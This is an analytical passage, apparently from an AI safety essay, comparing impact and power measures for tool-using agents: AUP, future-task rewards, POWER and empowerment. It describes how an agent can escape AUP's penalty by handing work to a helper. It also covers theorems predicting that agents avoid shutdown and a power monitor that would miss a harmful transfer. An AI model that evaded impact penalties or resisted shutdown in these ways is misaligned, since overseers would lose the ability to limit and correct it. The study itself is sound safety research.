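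Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that these measures refer to what the agent itself could do, so a helper lets it escape a limit on gaining ability, but not a limit on losing it. The helper must be outside the agent's control when it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities count as the agent's own, and building it must not trigger the penalty. Naiff and Goel regard these conditions as easy to meet. Delegation therefore defeats AUP's penalty on gains, which is the part that fixed the off-switch problem. For the same reason, an agent's own attainable values may be a poor measure of its efficacy if it has a tool that starts other agents and then leaves them alone.

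One fix is to replace the random goals with the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward, and to penalize increases in its future value. An agent mostly seeks power to do its task better, and it cannot get better at the task without raising that value. This closes some loopholes, but an agent that has handed its work to a helper can still avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

The choice of ∅ also affects the score directly. If Payer's default is to make the transfer because a bill is due, then keeping the money is the action we score. The differences are again 9 and 0.9, but the scale is now 1 + 9 = 10, so the score is 0.99. Changing only the default has nearly doubled the agent's largest impact.

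Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, but note that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent scores a whole plan against doing nothing for the same length of time. This gives the agent a reason to close doors it opened within that window, but no reason to reverse older changes that other people have come to rely on. Reversing those changes could do serious harm. The score doesn't count effects that appear after the window.

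### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

AUP charges the agent for abilities it changes. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues instead pays it for abilities it keeps. In the basic form the agent earns a bonus proportional to

(1/|S|) · Σ E[ γᴺ ]

where the sum runs over every possible goal state and N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach it. On its own, this bonus rewards interference, as the starting-state baseline does. In the researchers' smallest example, the world moves from a first state to a second unless the agent intervenes, and nobody can go back. With γ at 0.9, the agent does better by blocking the move unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

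Their remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the default course so far. Both agents set out for the goal, and the bonus arrives only when the slower one gets there:

(1/|S|) · Σ E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

N′ is the reference agent's number of steps. A goal that was going to become unreachable anyway now adds nothing to the bonus, so the agent gains nothing by protecting it. For Payer, the sum is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 if it waits and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 if it transfers the money. The drop of 0.5 equals Payer's relative reachability score, and Drafter's drop of 0.025 also equals its score. In the sushi restaurant, the agent with the basic bonus took the dish off the belt once per episode, and the agent with the reference never took it. When a neural network approximated the bonus, they took it 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively.

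Chance complicates this. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone those times and protect the vase the rest of the time. That requires a reference world in which random events turn out as they do in the real one, and Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to do this outside a simulation.

The toy examples suggest that the basic bonus does not work as a capacity measure without changes, even though it scores a position and not an action. Reader gets 1, Payer 0.95 and Drafter 0.925. Reader scores highest because its world contains only one possible goal, which is already met.

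### The agent's own options

Both methods concern what the agent can do afterwards, which is not quite the same as what it does to the world. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task bonus as depending on the agent's "own ability". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same observation about AUP and contrasts AUP with the paper's own constraint on harm to the person affected.

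The difference shows up if Reader gets a command that permanently ends its session. Reader can collect no reward after quitting, so its one attainable value falls from 10 to 1, and quitting scores 9/10. A program that can only read files and quit therefore has more efficacy, measured by largest AUP score, than one that can give money away. The recall tool that lowered Payer's relative reachability also lowers its AUP score, from 0.55 to 1.8/18.1, or about 0.10.

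AUP does improve on counting states in how it treats stakes, because rewards can differ in size. Suppose one agent has both Payer's and Logger's tools, and a single auxiliary reward gives 1,000 per step while the money is there and 1 per step while the log is blank. Doing nothing is worth 10,010. Transferring the money lowers that by 9,000, for a score of 0.90, and writing the line lowers it by 9, for a score of 0.0009. This is the desired ordering, but it comes entirely from the designer's choice of 1,000 and 1. It also holds only when both actions are scored in a shared model. If Payer and Logger are scored separately, the scale term cancels the difference in reward size. Lindner and colleagues make a related criticism, that these measures still need someone to specify which effects are good or bad.

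### Without optimal values

Nobody can compute an optimal value for a language-model agent with a browser and a mailbox, but one could approximate the comparison by running trials. The agent would attempt a set of tasks after a proposed action, and the same tasks after a default such as an empty reply or a request for approval, to see how often it succeeds in each case. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, a system in which a language model imitates the real tools so that risky actions have no consequences. Something similar might be used to run the trials. The result would reflect the agent's actual skill, which optimal values ignore. However, each action would need many runs, and every mistake in the imitation would carry over into the trials.

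Developers currently have a much coarser substitute in the labels that Model Context Protocol servers can attach to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that the specification treats these labels as advisory. A "destructive" label would separate Payer from Reader, but it would separate Payer from Logger only if whoever wrote the labels thought a log line too trivial to count.

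Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty, a sum of absolute differences from a default action, but replace the optimal values with scores from any chosen evaluators. This makes the penalty computable for language-model agents, but it now measures how differently the evaluators rate the action and the default, rather than what the agent could achieve. If none of the evaluators checks for lasting effects, the penalty for Payer's transfer can be zero. If one of them rates writing style, the penalty for a clumsy sentence can be high even though the sentence rules out no future options.

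## POWER: average attainable value

We can measure an agent's capacity by averaging its attainable values over many goals, instead of comparing them between acting and doing nothing. Turner and colleagues developed such a measure, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It is based on what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most things anyone might want. A person in handcuffs has little power because almost every plan is harder to carry out.

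As a rating for deployments, POWER repairs several faults of the earlier measures, but it depends heavily on which goals go into the average.

### Two corrections to an average

A probability distribution over reward functions describes the range of goals. The average optimal value of a state is its expected optimal value when the goal is drawn from that distribution. For Payer, suppose γ = 0.9 and the two earlier goals, money kept and money transferred, are equally likely. Their optimal values are 10 and 9 before the transfer, which average 9.5, and 0 and 10 after it, which average 5. The average falls when the agent gives up its choice, as it should.

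But the 10 and the 9 should be equal, since Payer can fully secure either outcome. The extra point comes from the money being there at the start, which earns the agent a reward whatever it does. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s), the reward for the agent's current state.

The other fault is one of scale. At γ = 0.99 the same two values are 100 and 99, and at 0.999 they are 1,000 and 999. They grow without limit as γ approaches 1, although the agent's options have not changed. The rewards that follow the present step have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum gives the definition:

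POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s for the goal drawn, and E averages over the goals. POWER is thus the highest weighted average of future rewards the agent could get, averaged over the goals it might have. Before the transfer, Payer gets (0.1/0.9) × (10 − 1) = 1 for one goal and (0.1/0.9) × (9 − 0) = 1 for the other, so its POWER is 1. Afterwards it gets 0 and 1, so its POWER is 1/2. Any other discount rate gives the same results. POWER also doesn't require choosing a time horizon, which is one reason Turner and colleagues prefer it to empowerment.

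No state's POWER can exceed the expected maximum reward over all states in the model, E[max R]. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and stay there. The bound on reversible changes also applies to POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

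### The four deployments

If each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, all four toy deployments reach the upper bound, so each one's POWER is the expected maximum of n draws, where n is its number of states. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, and integrating 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1 gives an expected maximum of n/(n + 1).

| Deployment | States | POWER at the start | Excess over 1/2 | POWER after acting |
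|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Drafter | 4 | 4/5 | 0.30 | 4/5 |
| Payer | 2 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 1/2 |
| Logger | 2 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 1/2 |

Reader's 1/2 is the average reward of an agent with no influence. Subtracting it gives Reader a score of zero, as an agent that can change nothing should have. The subtraction also works in a world that changes on its own. If Reader sits in a room with a running clock, its future is a fixed weighted average of rewards, and the expected value of that average is still 1/2. The clock therefore doesn't raise Reader's POWER, although it did raise the number of states counted as reachable.

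A new tool cannot lower POWER as long as the goals stay the same. The recall tool that lowered Payer's relative reachability leaves its starting POWER at 2/3 and raises its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 after the transfer. An agent whose only option is to cancel a standing order also has a POWER of 2/3, since it decides which of two lasting outcomes occurs. POWER also fully counts changes that Drafter can reverse, which matters if the drafts are price lists for a shop.

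POWER also depends on how well an agent can stay in a state. Suppose Drafter has only two versions, A and B, and a script restores A one step after anyone installs B. Two states are reachable, the same number as for Payer. Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of a state with this structure as (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is below Payer's 0.67 because the agent can visit B but cannot keep it.

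In the same paper, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By that definition, Payer's transfer gives up POWER, reducing the agent's from 2/3 to 1/2. A monitor that raised an alarm only when an agent gained POWER would therefore miss the one action in the example that costs anybody money.

The order of the scores is a larger problem. Drafter scores higher than Payer, and Payer ties with Logger. If Logger could choose among nine wordings of its one permanent line, it would have ten states and a POWER of 10/11, well above both Drafter and Payer. Finer descriptions also inflate the score. If Payer can pick the minute at which the money leaves and the model records that minute, Payer has 1,441 states and a POWER above 0.999 when γ is close to 1.

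### Which goals go into the average

This inflation occurs because the rewards are independent, so "money gone at 10:01" and "money gone at 10:02" can have quite different values to an agent. If every state in which the money has gone carries the same reward, regardless of the time, Payer's POWER returns to 2/3. The distribution over goals therefore determines which differences between states matter, and someone has to specify it. Changing the distribution to give larger rewards to states with higher stakes would also separate Payer from Logger.

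POWER also depends on the shape of the reward distribution, even when that distribution is the same for every state. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise has a reward of 0. Reader's POWER is then 0.01, Payer's is about 0.02 and Drafter's is about 0.04, nearly twice Payer's. If the chance is 99%, all three values are within 0.01 of one another. A POWER threshold in a safety rule is therefore meaningful only if the rule also specifies the distribution.

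Some distributions over goals even reverse the ranking. In the main example in Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. If the distribution puts all its probability on a goal that rewards being shut down and nothing else, the shut-down state has the maximum possible POWER. A state inside either room has zero POWER, because the agent can't reach the shut-down state from there.

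Turner and colleagues reply by comparing states across many distributions at once. From any starting distribution, they generate others by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. They write that state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many reassignments give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more POWER than s.

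Suppose an agent has to choose between a dead end, D, and a pair of states, X and Y, between which it can move freely or stay put. Exactly one of the three states carries a reward of 1. If it is D, then D has a POWER of 1 and X has 0. If it is X or Y, then X has a POWER of 1 and D has 0. X therefore has more POWER than D in two of the three cases.

The general proof works by swapping labels. If the options open from s include a relabelled copy of the options open from s′, the swap turns any distribution that favours s′ into one that favours s. No two distributions turn into the same one, so those favouring s′ never outnumber those favouring s. If s also offers an option outside the copy that is the single best choice for some goal, the ranking does not hold in the other direction.

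The vote supports the judgement that Payer has more POWER before the transfer than after it, without requiring anyone to choose a distribution. But it only ranks states within one model and does not measure how much their POWER differs. It also needs an exact copy of the options, which Turner and colleagues concede is a demanding condition. They relax it for γ = 1, where only the long-run share of time in each state counts, not the route there. All votes have equal weight, although Turner and colleagues grant that some assignments of reward may be more likely than others in practice. The vote also cannot distinguish Payer from Logger, because it treats lost money and an extra log line as interchangeable labels.

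Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this counting argument with an example called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Thorstad says one can accept this conclusion, in which case designers could keep agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or one can say that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, but then counting states no longer supports the original conclusion about shutdown.

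He uses the example against the argument that AI agents will seek power, but it seems to be at least as strong an objection to POWER as a measure of efficacy. Logger, with its nine wordings, is a small version of Dreamland. The second solution, giving trivially different states the same reward, is probably right, and it makes POWER depend on someone's judgment of which differences are trivial.

### Rankings without a distribution

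Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a limit on how far a better definition could avoid the choice. He replaces the endless process of an MDP with a finite decision tree, and rewards at every step with a utility for each final outcome. Each position offers the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. A stricter version requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Two further versions allow the outcomes to be relabelled before the sets are compared, much as Turner and colleagues do.

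Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumes that the distribution of goals favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. If one position's lotteries contain the other's, such an agent is more likely than not to pick it, and if they contain them with room to spare, it does so with probability 1. The results are weaker when the containment depends on relabelling. Plain containment then guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to pick the more powerful position as the other.

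All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do better. His proof uses two positions, shown here with four outcomes for simplicity. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

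| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance at the one good outcome. So the position that random agents tend to prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each position has an average best value of 0.6. The positions are therefore equal under the kind of average POWER uses, though hardly any of the agents described above would value them equally.

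Tarsney also considers a measure that doesn't use utilities. It takes the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. Reader would score 1/2, Payer and Logger 3/4, and Drafter 15/16, the same order as under POWER. The proof applies to this measure too.

The gaps disappear near the top of the scale, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has at least as good a position as any other agent, whatever the distribution. Tarsney calls this absolute power and has world domination in mind. But "any outcome" covers only the outcomes the modeller has listed, so Drafter has absolute power over its four drafts, and each of the other toy agents has it over the states in its own model. AlphaGo is near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix for the same reason, despite its mastery of the board.

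*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) first defines a ranking that uses no prior over goals, in which one position dominates another if it is at least as good for every possible utility function. It defines single-number versions separately, after the ranking. The paper is about a person who takes advice from an AI system, so it measures the value the person can guarantee against the worst messages the adviser might send. When the adviser's influence is set to zero, the definition reduces to the plain ranking.

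In the toy deployments, this kind of ranking places Payer at least as high before the transfer as after it, provided that the present step does not count. It does not rank Payer against Drafter in a world that contains both money and drafts, because Payer does better for goals about the money and Drafter does better for goals about the text. Leaving them unranked seems more honest than comparing 2/3 with 4/5, but a regulator who needs one scale for all agents cannot use such a ranking.

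### The agent in the position

Turner and colleagues point out that relying on optimal values has an odd result. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. A more practical example with language-model agents is a login form for a payment system. If Reader is given the form, some policy types the correct password at the first attempt. Measured by optimal value, Reader then has Payer's options, even if it has no way to find the password.

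To fix this, they replace the optimal value in the formula with the value of the policy the agent would actually follow if it had each goal, which is roughly the best policy it knows about. Their example is an environment with an astronomical number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to a first end state and half to a second. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that explores at random soon learns to reach the first, second and fifth, but it will almost certainly not find the third or fourth in any reasonable time.

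With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the scores at the start and after going each way are:

| Agent | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Has found three end states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Acts optimally | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An optimal agent has more POWER on the right-hand side, but an agent that has explored only a little has more on the other side. So an agent can gain this kind of POWER by learning as well as by moving.

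This suboptimal variant responds to competence, as a measure of efficacy should. A Drafter that picks versions at random scores 1/2, the same as Reader, instead of the perfect Drafter's 4/5. But a Drafter that misunderstands every request and reliably installs the worst of the four versions scores 1/5, the expected minimum of four draws. This is as far below 1/2 as the perfect Drafter's score is above it, even though both Drafters affect the draft equally strongly and dependably. Suboptimal POWER measures how well an agent achieves its goal, so an agent that makes large changes nobody asked for can get a low score.

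To compute the variant, a developer would also have to know what the agent would do under every goal in the distribution, including goals that no customer has ever given it.

### Capacity and inclination

Turner and colleagues found a case in which most optimal agents move towards states with less POWER. The claim that an optimal agent will usually move towards states with more POWER is therefore not true by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's complaint that some definitions do make the usefulness of power a tautology, and therefore uninteresting.

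In their counterexample, an agent chooses between going north and going northeast. At γ = 1 with uniform rewards, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three lasting outcomes. Northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can then reach only two of the three. Yet north is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and northeast with a probability of 2/3. North is a detour to the two outcomes that both routes share, so it is optimal only if the third outcome is the best one, which happens a third of the time. The detour doesn't lower POWER, because a brief delay doesn't change a long-run average, but an optimal agent still avoids unnecessary delay.

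A high POWER score therefore doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do, but this isn't a defect, because POWER measures capacity. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. A position of high POWER is equally useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales. A company would still want to know which of its agents hold such positions.

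Later theorems concern whether agents tend to seek power, and leave the measure itself largely unchanged. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It requires only that they be retargetable, meaning that changing the settings of the decision procedure can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. In a Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Three different utilities can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit in four, so twice as many settings lead the player to stay alive as to die. In general, if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes corresponds to n separate settings that lead to another, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The theorem does not apply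 to a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, because that procedure is not retargetable. The paper still defines power-seeking as moving towards states with high average optimal value, so the measure still assumes optimal play.

They also warn that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals, since reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network pursues reward elsewhere. Thorstad makes a related objection to the whole style of argument. He argues that reassigning an agent's values among outcomes reveals little about how the agent could have turned out. For example, he prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her, and he isn't lucky to have decent values just because there are many other crimes he might have committed.

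Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already narrowed the set of goals in a way that partly meets this. They consider only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that it has learned one of these at random. The agent then enters a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training and in which one of its actions shuts it down. Training does not determine the rewards of the new states, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for being shut down, which the agent collects once, with the reward for a state it can revisit repeatedly. An agent that would have chosen shutdown under the original goal avoids it under the new one. They conclude that with n such states, the agent avoids shutdown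 under n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% when n is 9.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that γ is high, and Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like others to relax. The prediction also depends, as POWER does, on how finely the modeller describes the surroundings. Because n is the number of states, a more detailed description raises the predicted share of agents that resist shutdown, even if the agents and their surroundings stay the same.

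## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions determine what follows

Empowerment is the most that an observer could learn about an agent's actions by looking only at what happens afterwards. If every action leads to the same result, the observer learns nothing and the agent's empowerment is zero. Unlike POWER, empowerment is defined without reference to goals.

*Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the idea. They wanted a single quantity that could guide a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot without being designed separately for each. Evolution gives feedback mostly through death, which they thought was too little to learn from, so they looked for a more immediate sign that an organism is well placed. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person.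 They used information theory to measure this because counting the available actions would not capture it, since several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

### Information through an unreliable tool

Suppose Payer's transfer tool fails half the time. Call the agent's action A (keep or transfer) and the place where the money is one step later S. The entropy of S is the number of bits someone learns, on average, by finding out where the money is:

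H(S) = − Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s)

Some of those bits reflect the agent's choice and the rest reflect the faulty tool. Mutual information keeps only the agent's part, by subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

If the agent attempts a transfer half the time, the money leaves with a probability of 1/4, and H(S) is 0.811 bits. An agent that keeps the money leaves no uncertainty, whereas an attempted transfer leaves a full bit, so the average remainder is 0.5. The mutual information is 0.311 bits. Other habits give other values:

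| Share of attempts | Chance the money leaves | H(S) | H(S given A) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.322 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any habit can achieve, which here is 0.322 bits. It depends only on what each action would lead to, not on what the agent tends to do. If an agent always attempts the transfer, the mutual information is zero, because the state of the account can't give any information about a choice that never varies, but the capacity is still 0.322 bits.

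### The definition and how to compute it

Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what follows the last of them:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over whole action sequences. With the faulty tool, Payer's empowerment is 0.56 bits over two steps and 0.99 bits over ten, because more steps give it more chances to retry a failed transfer.

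The probabilities in the formula have to describe what happens when someone sets the action, not which actions and outcomes occur together. For example, a program that sends an alert whenever a payment fails does not cause the failures, even though its alerts match them perfectly. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the field, therefore requires that nothing else causes both the action and the outcome, and that the outcome does not influence the action.

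Once those probabilities are known, the usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works by repeated correction:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes: d = Σ p(s | a) · log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ].
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2ᵈ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
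4. Repeat until the average of d stops changing. That average is the capacity.

For one attempt with the faulty tool, d starts at 0.415 for keeping the money and 0.208 for transferring it. Keeping has the more distinctive result, so the first correction lowers the probability of attempting a transfer from 0.5 to 0.464. This probability settles at 0.4, where d is 0.322 for both actions.

Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. An agent with 16 tools has about a trillion sequences of ten calls. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) considered the algorithm too slow for a robot, so in *Efficient Empowerment* they replaced it with a neural-network approximation. They tested the approximation only on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they already knew.

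If every action has only one possible result, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is highest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, which an agent can arrange by choosing its action sequences with suitable probabilities. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

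### Empowerment over the state of the world

If S is the state of the world, Reader has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, Drafter has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and Payer and Logger each have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For these four, empowerment is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

Empowerment improves on counting reachable states when the world changes by itself. As with POWER, a clock in Reader's room makes no difference to the score. If someone else rolls a die there, all six faces become reachable, but Reader's actions carry no information about which one comes up. Gaining a tool can't lower empowerment, and Payer still has one bit after it gains the recall tool.

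Trivial differences are a bigger problem for empowerment than for the earlier measures. A Logger that can write any of ten permanent lines has 10 bits after ten steps, compared with Payer's 1. If the model records the minute at which the money leaves, Payer's score rises to 10.5 bits over a day. Weights could fix this in relative reachability and in POWER, but empowerment doesn't include any. Klyubin and colleagues consider the measure's greatest strength to be that nobody has to assign meaning to states or actions. That may well be a strength for a robot with no task, but as a measure of efficacy, empowerment can never score lost money differently from an extra log line unless someone changes the measure.

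Most published calculations also assume that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and cannot react to what happens along the way. Salge and colleagues call this the open-loop case. They expected feedback to make little difference usually, though they cite one example in which it increased empowerment.

For tool-using agents, the difference could be very large. Suppose Payer's bank responds to each transfer request with a random six-digit code that the agent must type back. A sequence of actions fixed in advance contains the right code one time in a million, so Payer's open-loop empowerment is about half a millionth of a bit. If Payer can read the code before typing it, its empowerment is a full bit.

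Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows the starting state. Suppose a command switches an account from open to frozen or from frozen to open, and the account is equally likely to be in either state. An agent that doesn't know the current state has zero empowerment, because the account is equally likely to end up open or frozen whether or not the agent uses the command. An agent that knows the current state can choose the final one, so it has one bit of empowerment. A read-only tool can therefore raise an agent's empowerment over the world, provided the agent also has a tool that acts. This seems right for a measure of efficacy, since efficacy includes perception as well as effect.

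### Empowerment over what the agent sees

In the original definition, S is the reading on the agent's own sensor, not the state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that an organism could in principle work out for itself, so they excluded effects it cannot perceive. For example, they write, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient will never know about this control without perceiving the result.

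For Reader, the sensor reading is the text of whichever file it opens. If all eight files differ, its choice fully determines what it sees, and it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. (Counting the view with no file open as a ninth reading would make this 3.17.) The other deployments depend on what their tools report back:

| Deployment | World states | Own sensors, if the agent sees the result | Own sensors, if a change returns no result |
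|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Drafter | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Payer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logger | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sensor version ranks the one harmless deployment first. It also gives zero to an agent that sends money away and receives no confirmation. Many real tools don't report the result back to the agent either. For example, an agent that emails a customer may never learn what the customer did next.

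*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes an agent that moves on an endless grid and can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each outcome now includes where the box ends up. If the sensor shows only the agent's own position, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

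Conversely, an agent that only observes can have positive empowerment. In *Keep Your Options Open*, a founding paper on empowerment, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) laid a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and let it only tilt its head, while an infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front. The robot changed nothing on the desk, but its empowerment ranged almost fourfold, from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on how finely they divided up the tilts and distances.

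The sensor version can still be a useful motive for a robot. In the same paper, a simulated agent could push a cart left or right and see the angle of a pole hinged on top. At each step, it chose the push that led to the state with the most empowerment over the next ten steps. It kept the pole upright without being told to, because a pole that has fallen too far will land in the same place whatever the agent does. An agent looking for a good position has reason to care about what it can perceive, but a regulator who wants to know what the agent can do to other people should count those effects whether or not the agent can perceive them.

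Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call the two versions observation empowerment and state empowerment, and ask anyone who reports the second to flag it. They also require comparisons between systems to use the same time horizon, resolution and assumed noise. State empowerment needs access to the full state of the environment, which they expect mainly in simulators. It also requires deciding where the agent ends and the environment begins. For example, if the state includes a record of which files Reader has opened, even Reader's state empowerment is 8 bits over eight steps.

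### The proposed score from 0 to 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe an impact variable η in the footnote where they suggest empowerment for the control factor. It takes values between 0 and 1, and they attribute it to Klyubin and colleagues. An agent has constrained impact if η is below 0.33, intermediate impact if it is from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive impact if it is 0.67 or above. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that empowerment approaches zero for observation-only agents.

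None of the three founding papers defines such a scale or the cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. They measure empowerment in bits, and many of their results are well above 1. In the 2005 experiments on evolving sensors and actuators, for example, the values run from 2.807 to 4.322 bits. One of those experiments has a ceiling of 4 bits, but only because the agent's sensor has 16 possible readings. Salge and colleagues say empowerment can be any non-negative real number, and *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a more recent primer, also uses bits. Someone may have normalised empowerment elsewhere, but the attribution looks mistaken.

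The claim that observation-only agents have zero empowerment holds for all such agents only if S is the state of the world outside the agent. The footnote defines empowerment as the capacity to influence future sensory inputs. On that definition, Reader has 3 bits and the robot dog has up to 2, while an agent that watches a fixed camera feed has zero because it cannot choose what it sees.

A missing citation wouldn't matter much if the scale worked, and there is an obvious way to build one. An agent with k actions can convey at most log₂ k bits in one step, so dividing by log₂ k always gives a number between 0 and 1. Here are the results for world states:

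| Deployment | Actions | Empowerment | Normalised | Grade by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 8 | 0 | 0 | Observation only |
| Drafter | 4 | 2 | 1 | Comprehensive |
| Payer | 2 | 1 | 1 | Comprehensive |
| Logger | 2 | 1 | 1 | Comprehensive |
| Payer with 14 read-only tools | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | Constrained |

The normalised score measures how few of an agent's actions are redundant. An agent that can add one trivial line to a log gets the highest possible score. A developer could lower an agent's score at will by adding harmless tools. Payer, for example, drops from comprehensive to constrained when someone gives it fourteen lookup tools, although it can still give away the same amount of money. The sensor version gives an even stranger result, a score of 3/3 = 1 for Reader.

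Longer horizons do not help, because the upper limit over n steps is n · log₂ k bits. After ten steps Drafter and Payer both score 0.1, and all the scores shrink towards zero as n grows.

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of states in the model is more promising. If the agent can set some yes-or-no facts and has no influence over the rest, the score is the share of all these facts that it controls. A cut-off at 0.33 would then mean control of about a third of them, which loosely resembles Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of comprehensive impact as approaching full control of the environment. But Drafter, Payer and Logger still score 1 in their own small models, and Reader's score is 0/0. If the modeller adds ten facts that Payer can't affect, its score falls to 1/11. An agent that could switch a national payment system on or off might score only 0.001, because that could be one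 fact in a thousand.

### Horizons and histories

Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on other grounds, in an appendix comparing it with POWER. They argue that it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon, n, is the main free variable. POWER also has a free variable, the discount rate γ, but it always converges as γ approaches 1, whereas empowerment may never converge as n grows.

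For example, a website might let an agent choose one of four banners at every odd-numbered step and show its own banner at every even-numbered step. The agent's empowerment is 2 bits over one step, 0 over two, 2 over three, and continues to alternate. Its POWER with uniform rewards approaches 0.65, the average of 4/5 for the steps it controls and 1/2 for the steps it does not.

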